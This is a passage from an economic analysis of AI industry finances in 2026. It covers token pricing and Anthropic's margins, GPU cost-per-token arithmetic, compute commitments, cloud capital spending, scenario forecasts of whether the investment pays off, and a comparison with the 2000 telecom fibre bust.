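EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) allows a narrower test that counts computing but not researchers' pay. If all $2.4 billion of serving costs were computing, about $6.5 billion of the computing expense was for research, and prices could have fallen 45% before gross profit no longer covered that $6.5 billion.

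Lower prices usually bring more use, and the provider earns the difference between price and serving cost on each extra token. The next table assumes that serving cost per token stays the same.

| Price cut | Gross profit at first-half use | Use needed to cover research and development | Use needed to keep gross profit at $13.9 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | $9.7 billion | unchanged | 1.4 times |
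| 40% | $7.4 billion | 1.3 times | 1.9 times |
| 50% | $5.7 billion | 1.7 times | 2.4 times |
| 70% | $2.5 billion | 3.9 times | 5.6 times |
| 80% | $0.9 billion | 11 times | 16 times |

With an elasticity of 0.7, in line with some of the demand studies, halving the price would raise use about 1.6-fold. Anthropic's gross profit would be about $9.3 billion, a third less than before but nearly enough to pay for research and development. If serving cost per token also halved, use would need to grow only 1.4-fold to cover research and development. Cutting prices by 80% across all of Anthropic's models, as with Luna, would be ruinous unless serving costs also fell, because serving already takes 15% of revenue.

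Anthropic's actual price cuts were much smaller than 26% and reduced its third-quarter revenue by only 3% to 4%. In Ramp's data, Anthropic's effective price fell 22% between 1 August and early September, but part of that fall came from greater use of cached tokens and cheaper models, which cost Anthropic less to serve.

Rising development costs threaten Anthropic's margin more than price cuts do. If research and development had cost 43% more in the first half, it would have used up the whole gross profit even without a price cut. Anthropic's combined spending on computing for serving and development rose 77% in the third quarter.

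### Which version of premise 4 survives

Token prices fell for most models in 2026, contrary to the forecast that they would rise. Development costs rose, but developers spread them over more tokens. Some prices may still rise as temporary discounts end. Developers can also charge more for each new flagship, as OpenAI did with Astra, but rivals have usually offered similar quality for less within months.

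The argument that markups must persist somewhere is much stronger. For a developer to keep building larger models without new money from investors, its customers together must pay enough above serving cost to cover development. Anthropic came close in the first half of 2026, when its customers paid about 96% of all its costs. No particular price has to rise, and a buyer's bill can fall if there are enough other buyers.

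Investors can cover the difference for years. According to the accounts that Cape Fear Advisors summarised, about 62 cents of every dollar OpenAI spent in 2025 did not come from customers. Most investors presumably expect future customers to repay them, which would again require prices above serving cost. If competition removes those markups, investors will have paid for part of today's models, and developers will find it harder to raise money for the next ones.

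## Chips, data centres and spending already promised

In this section, total cost means the industry's capital spending on chips and data centres. Cheaper tokens affect it slowly, because companies spend or promise the money years ahead.

### How a chip becomes a cost per token

An owner buys a chip once and earns the money back over several years of selling tokens. Matsuoka (2026), in *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030*, spreads the price over the chip's working life and adds the cost of running it:

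cost per hour = (chip price × 1.5) ÷ (8,760 × years of life) + power + operations

Nvidia's GB300 cost about $55,000 in 2026. Multiplying by 1.5 to cover the rest of the server, the network and the building gives $82,500, or $2.35 an hour over four years of 8,760 hours each. The chip draws 1.4 kilowatts and cooling adds 30%, so at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour power costs 15 cents an hour. Staff and maintenance add 25 cents, for a total of $2.75 an hour.

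Matsuoka leaves out the cost of money. Lenders want interest and shareholders want a return. If the owner must earn r a year over a life of T years, then

yearly payment = purchase price × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−T)

At 12% over four years, the payment is about $27,200 a year, or $3.10 an hour. The total rises to $3.50 an hour, of which power is only 4%.

Suppose the chip produces 5,000 tokens a second when busy, or 18 million an hour. The cost per million tokens then depends on how long the chip lasts and how much of that time it is busy.

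| Useful life | Busy 90% of the time | Busy 60% | Busy 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 27 cents | 40 cents | 80 cents |
| 4 years | 22 cents | 32 cents | 65 cents |
| 6 years | 17 cents | 25 cents | 50 cents |

Doubling the life from three years to six cuts the cost by 38%, and tripling the share of time in use cuts it by two-thirds. Real costs vary even more. Matsuoka cites a study in which the cost of producing a million output tokens on an H100 ranged from $0.21 to $15.25, depending on how many requests the chip received.

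The useful life of this equipment is disputed. Companies charge its price to their accounts in yearly portions, called depreciation. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Alphabet, Google's parent, generally depreciates servers over six years and data centres over seven to 40. Matsuoka assumes four years for everything. A six-year life with a 12% return gives $2.69 an hour, so the short life he assumes and the cost of capital he leaves out roughly cancel out. But an owner short of power may scrap chips that still work to make room for newer ones, because the next generation of Nvidia chips reads about 2.2 times as much data from memory per watt as the H100.

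Today's building will also raise costs for years through depreciation. Alphabet spent $51.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about 65% of it on servers and networks. That quarter's purchases will add roughly $6 billion to $8 billion to its costs every year for the next six years.

Once the owner has bought the chip, running it costs 40 cents an hour, or about 2.4 cents per million tokens at 90% use. An owner with no better offer will sell tokens at any price above that, just as a developer will sell a finished model at a price too low to recover the training cost.

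### Purchase commitments

Most developers rent their chips, often under multi-year purchase commitments. By 30 September 2026, Anthropic had promised to spend about $895.4 billion on computing and infrastructure, $447.5 billion of it before the end of 2030, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). Six weeks later the total was $900.9 billion, according to an amended prospectus cited in EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

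| Period | Amount due | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $71 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | $117 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | $449.3 billion | $30 billion |

The first year's payments alone, $70.7 billion, exceed Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue of about $68 billion. Computing costs were 58% of revenue that quarter. To keep that share while making these payments, Anthropic would need to increase its revenue by about 25% every quarter. Revenue grew faster than that over the third quarter as a whole, but growth seems to have slowed sharply in August.

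Some of Anthropic's spending commitments are firmer than others. It must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, though it pays only as they deliver it, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). Its contract with SpaceX is worth $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but either side can leave on 90 days' notice, according to *Meet the father of Claude*, by the investment firm inter.capital.

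While a developer is committed to a fixed contract for chips, making tokens cheaper lets it produce more of them but doesn't lower its bill. Suppose it has promised $10 billion a year for chips that can produce 10,000 trillion tokens, at $1 per million. Its engineers then halve the chip time per token, so the same chips can produce 20,000 trillion. If customers want them all, the cost per million falls to 50 cents. If they want 15,000 trillion, a quarter of the chips stand idle and the cost is 67 cents. If they want no more than before, the cost stays at $1.

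Under contracts like these, if Anthropic had halved its serving cost in the first half of 2026, it would have received the $1.2 billion saving as spare chips. It could have used them for research or to sell more tokens, but to lower its bill, it would have had to sign fewer contracts in earlier years.

In June 2026, customers had committed to about $10.8 billion of future purchases from Anthropic, far less than Anthropic had promised to spend. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) explains that many contracts let customers cut back or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic has been offering discounts to customers who sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend.

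Amodei has defended buying early. A developer loses customers to rivals if it orders too little and may be unable to pay if it orders too much, so he says Anthropic plans around a pessimistic forecast, near the 10th percentile of outcomes. The commitments have still grown quickly. The first version of the prospectus, a week before the $895.4 billion figure, implied a total of up to $750 billion.

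### What the cloud companies are spending

Goldman Sachs expects the largest American cloud companies to raise their capital spending from about $800 billion in 2026 to $1.1 trillion in 2027, Phillips reported in October. The latest company results are broadly consistent with that forecast. Fitzgerald gives the forecasts of the four largest spenders, and Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, gives Microsoft's spending for the quarter.

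| Company | Forecast for 2026, in January | Forecast for 2026, in October | Spent in the third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion | $78.7 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion | $51.4 billion |
| Microsoft | $140 billion or more (Fitzgerald's estimate) | $170 billion | $45.2 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion | $34.9 billion |
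| Total | $640 billion or more | $720–740 billion | $210 billion |

The four had already spent more than $515 billion by the end of September, so they would end the year within their forecast if they spent no more in the fourth quarter than in the third. Goldman's $800 billion is about a tenth higher, perhaps because it counts a fifth company such as Oracle. Fitzgerald thinks a combined trillion dollars is likely in 2027. Microsoft lowered its 2026 forecast by $5 billion in October because suppliers delivered capacity late, but its finance chief, Amy Hood, said demand still exceeded supply.

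These sums include more than frontier AI. Amazon's cloud business accounted for $51.1 billion of its $78.7 billion, and part of that serves ordinary computing. But the sums cover only four companies. Gartner forecasts worldwide spending on AI infrastructure of $1.56 trillion in 2026 and $2.40 trillion in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Gartner Forecasts Global AI Spending Will Reach $4.05 Trillion in 2027* (2026).

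Meta is the clearest example of cheap tokens and rising capital spending going together. It expects to make Muse, its personal AI agent, more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. In the same quarter, it raised the low end of its spending forecast by $5 billion.

The spending has used up most of the companies' spare cash. In a year, the four companies' combined free cash flow, the money left after running the business and paying for equipment, fell from $209 billion to $62 billion. Amazon's fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion.

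### Why chip rents rose while token prices fell

GPU rental prices rose in 2026 while token prices fell, according to Phillips. Scarcity explains much of the rise. Memory makes up 40% to 50% of the cost of an AI chip's components, and Matsuoka reports that contract prices for ordinary memory rose about 90% in the first quarter. New memory factories will add little supply before 2027 or 2028. Delays in opening data centres make the shortage worse, and developers who need capacity immediately pay extra, as Anthropic did in the third quarter.

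Chip rents can rise while token prices fall, because a chip-hour produces more tokens every year. In a hypothetical example, rent rises from $2.00 to $2.60 an hour while better software doubles hourly output from 10 million to 20 million tokens. The cost per million tokens falls from 20 cents to 13. If competition halves the token price from 50 cents per million to 25, the seller's gross margin drops from 60% to 48%. The seller then earns 12 cents per million tokens instead of 30, and must sell 2.5 times as many to make the same gross profit.

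Memory makers, companies that own chips and buyers of tokens gain from this. Developers that rent chips at rising prices and sell tokens at falling prices see their margins shrink. Phillips concludes that the industry is "underwater" and that its position is getting worse. Anthropic's accounts support the second claim, since each dollar spent on computing brought in less revenue in the third quarter than in the second. They don't support the first, because revenue was still well above the cost of computing. A rise in hourly rent also doesn't by itself show that tokens cost more to produce.

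Old chips become more valuable in a shortage. Matsuoka measures cost per petabyte (a million gigabytes) read from memory, since memory usually limits how fast a model generates text. A new GB300 costs 17.4 cents per petabyte over its life, while a paid-off H100 costs 5.4 cents, so a company that bought early can undercut a newcomer and still make money.

### A scenario study of whether the investment pays

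Matsuoka, a computer scientist at the Japanese research institute RIKEN, published his study in July 2026. He asks first whether there will be enough work for the chips. Announced plans would raise the world's capacity about 2.64-fold between 2026 and 2029. Meanwhile the data that a chip must move for each token falls 30% a year. For the chips to be 90% busy in 2029, token use must grow each year by a factor g such that

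(0.7 × g)³ = 0.9 × 2.64

which gives g ≈ 1.9. If use grew only 1.5-fold a year, the chips would be about 45% busy. The threshold rises to 2.4 if efficiency improves 45% a year and falls to 1.6 if it improves 15%. Faster progress in making tokens cheap is therefore bad for the chips' owners unless customers respond with a great deal more use.

Token use has been growing faster than that. Google's monthly tokens rose about sevenfold in the year to May 2026. Matsuoka discounts such figures because they include AI summaries that users didn't request and agents rereading the same text. He puts underlying growth at two- to threefold, and doubts that this pace will last, since companies began rationing tokens in the first half of the year.

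On price, he divides tokens into a mass market, where sellers charge 30% more than the running cost of old chips, and a premium market for the best models. Under "sticky" pricing, contracts and switching costs hold the premium price at 40 cents per petabyte. Under "coupled" pricing, customers move work to cheaper models so readily that the premium price stays at seven times the mass price and falls with it, which would bring it to about 20 cents by 2029.

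A chip pays for itself if enough of its tokens sell at the premium price:

premium share needed = (new chip's cost − mass price) ÷ (premium price − mass price)

For a chip bought in 2026 under sticky pricing, this is (17.4 − 7.0) ÷ (40 − 7.0), or about 31%. Matsuoka thinks 10% to 20% of tokens can realistically earn the premium. The table's coupled figure for 2026 comes from the same formula, and the other figures are Matsuoka's.

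| Chips bought in | Premium share needed, sticky prices | Premium share needed, coupled prices |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 31% | 25% |
| 2027 | 8% to 11% | 8% to 11% |
| 2028–2029 | 10% to 17% | 21% to 38% if memory stays scarce |

Chips bought in 2026, at peak prices, earn back their cost in none of the cases, while chips bought in 2027 do so in all of them. For chips bought in 2028 and 2029, the outcome depends on whether premium prices hold, and companies are already signing the contracts for them.

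The 2027 result is less secure than it looks. Requiring a 12% return raises the share needed under sticky pricing from about 10% to 18% for chips bought in 2027, and from 31% to about 46% for chips bought in 2026. A six-year chip life would undo both increases, so the study's conclusion depends on how long chips generate revenue, which nobody yet knows for this generation.

Matsuoka gives a 25% chance to a crash, 25% to a market in which owners of old chips set prices, 20% to growth fast enough to keep every chip in use, 18% to a market in which premium prices hold, and 12% to a world split by export controls. These are personal judgements, and over five revisions his figure for the crash moved from 15% to 30% and back down to 25%. He wrote the study, which assesses both Anthropic and OpenAI, with help from Anthropic's Claude and comments on drafts from OpenAI's ChatGPT.

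Evidence since July is mixed. One of his warning signs was a price cut of more than 30% on a leading closed model, and OpenAI cut the output price of its Sol line by two-thirds between June and September. Another was token use growing while spending stalled, which happened among Ramp's customers in August and September. But OpenRouter's weekly traffic rose from about 31 trillion tokens in late May to 164 trillion in October, which is far above his threshold even if the two counts differ somewhat in method.

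### Gartner's forecast

Gartner (2026) estimated in April that AI companies would need close to $2 trillion of revenue a year by 2029. In October, it estimated that data-centre owners need a cumulative $8.5 trillion through 2030 to cover their spending and financing and earn a 12% return. Both forecasts assume that companies build what they have announced.

Hong (2026), in *The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself*, reports that the October estimate is based on capital spending of $7.5 trillion from 2025 through 2030, with nearly $2 trillion of it in 2030. Owners would have spent about $5.5 trillion by the end of 2029. Recovering that with a 12% return takes about $1.3 trillion a year if the equipment lasts six years and $1.8 trillion if it lasts four, not counting power and staff. The April figure of $2 trillion is therefore plausible, but only if equipment wears out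 or becomes obsolete quickly.

Gartner expects the owners to receive at most $3.6 trillion, which is $4.9 trillion less than the $8.5 trillion they need to break even. The most doubtful part of this estimate is the assumption that no more than 30% of AI revenue goes to data centres. If the $3.6 trillion is that 30%, total AI revenue over the period is about $12 trillion, and the owners would break even with 71% of it. Anthropic spent 58% of its third-quarter revenue on computing. A company that sells accounting software with an AI feature spends a far smaller share, so the average depends on how revenue is split between model developers and the companies that build on their models.

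OpenAI and Anthropic alone could reach $2 trillion in revenue by growing about 2.7-fold a year for three years, which is slower than they grew in 2024 or 2025. But few companies have kept up such growth from a base of $100 billion.

Forecasters disagree widely about how much revenue is needed. Bain puts it at $6 trillion a year by 2031 (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI spending is racing toward $1.5T a year*). Such figures are better read as a warning about current plans than as a prediction, because companies that see revenue falling short will cancel some of the building, which will lower the revenue needed.

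### Who pays if revenue falls short

Developers' shareholders are the first to bear the cost of this spending. Anthropic offered about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each in its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). That would raise $56 billion to $63 billion before fees, less than the computing payments due in the following year.

If a developer can't pay, its landlords take the loss. Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) points out that by the end of June Anthropic had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, and that other companies hold the buildings and chips. Those companies borrow against the tenant's promise to pay, so their lenders share the risk. Some of the power contracts run for 20 years, about four times as long as the chip leases.

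The big cloud companies can absorb much of this loss because they also earn money from advertising, shopping and office software. Their shareholders would bear it through write-downs, in which a company lowers the value of its equipment in its accounts. Gartner thinks more than $3.5 trillion of AI infrastructure could be at risk of write-downs by the end of 2030. It considers neoclouds, smaller firms that mainly rent out AI chips, more exposed because they have little other income.

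Oracle has a $523 billion backlog of signed orders, much of it from OpenAI, and buys Nvidia chips to fulfil them. Matsuoka traces how a shortfall at OpenAI would spread to Oracle's debts, then to Nvidia's orders and finally to the memory makers, whose new factories would open just as demand fell. But he warns against adding up the headline figures. OpenAI's reported $1.15 trillion of commitments mixes signed contracts with looser agreements, and Nvidia's planned $100 billion investment in OpenAI stalled at a letter of intent.

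Customers would probably gain at first, because owners with idle chips would sell tokens for little more than the cost of power and staff, which was an eighth to a ninth of the full cost in the worked example. Later, if many sellers had failed, the survivors might be able to charge more. None of this would recover the money already spent, but new spending would fall, lowering the industry's yearly total.

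Telecom companies went through something similar around 2000. They borrowed heavily to lay optical fibre, expecting internet traffic to grow much faster than it did. New equipment also let each strand carry far more data, so the world needed less fibre than planners had assumed. Efficient software now reduces the chips needed per token in much the same way. Prices collapsed, and Global Crossing and WorldCom filed for bankruptcy in 2002. Shareholders and lenders took the losses, while later owners bought the networks cheaply and internet users had low prices for years.

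The comparison with fibre fails in two important ways. Much of the fibre lay unused from the start, whereas AI chips are scarce and their rents are rising. A glut is therefore less imminent, though current scarcity is little guide to 2029. A glut of chips would also be worse, because fibre lasts for decades and traffic could eventually grow to fill it. An $82,500 GB300 with a four-year life loses about $20,600 of its value in each year it stands idle, and its owner would have to replace it by the time demand caught up. Only the buildings and power connections, about a third of Alphabet's spending, could remain useful until demand grew, as the fibre did.
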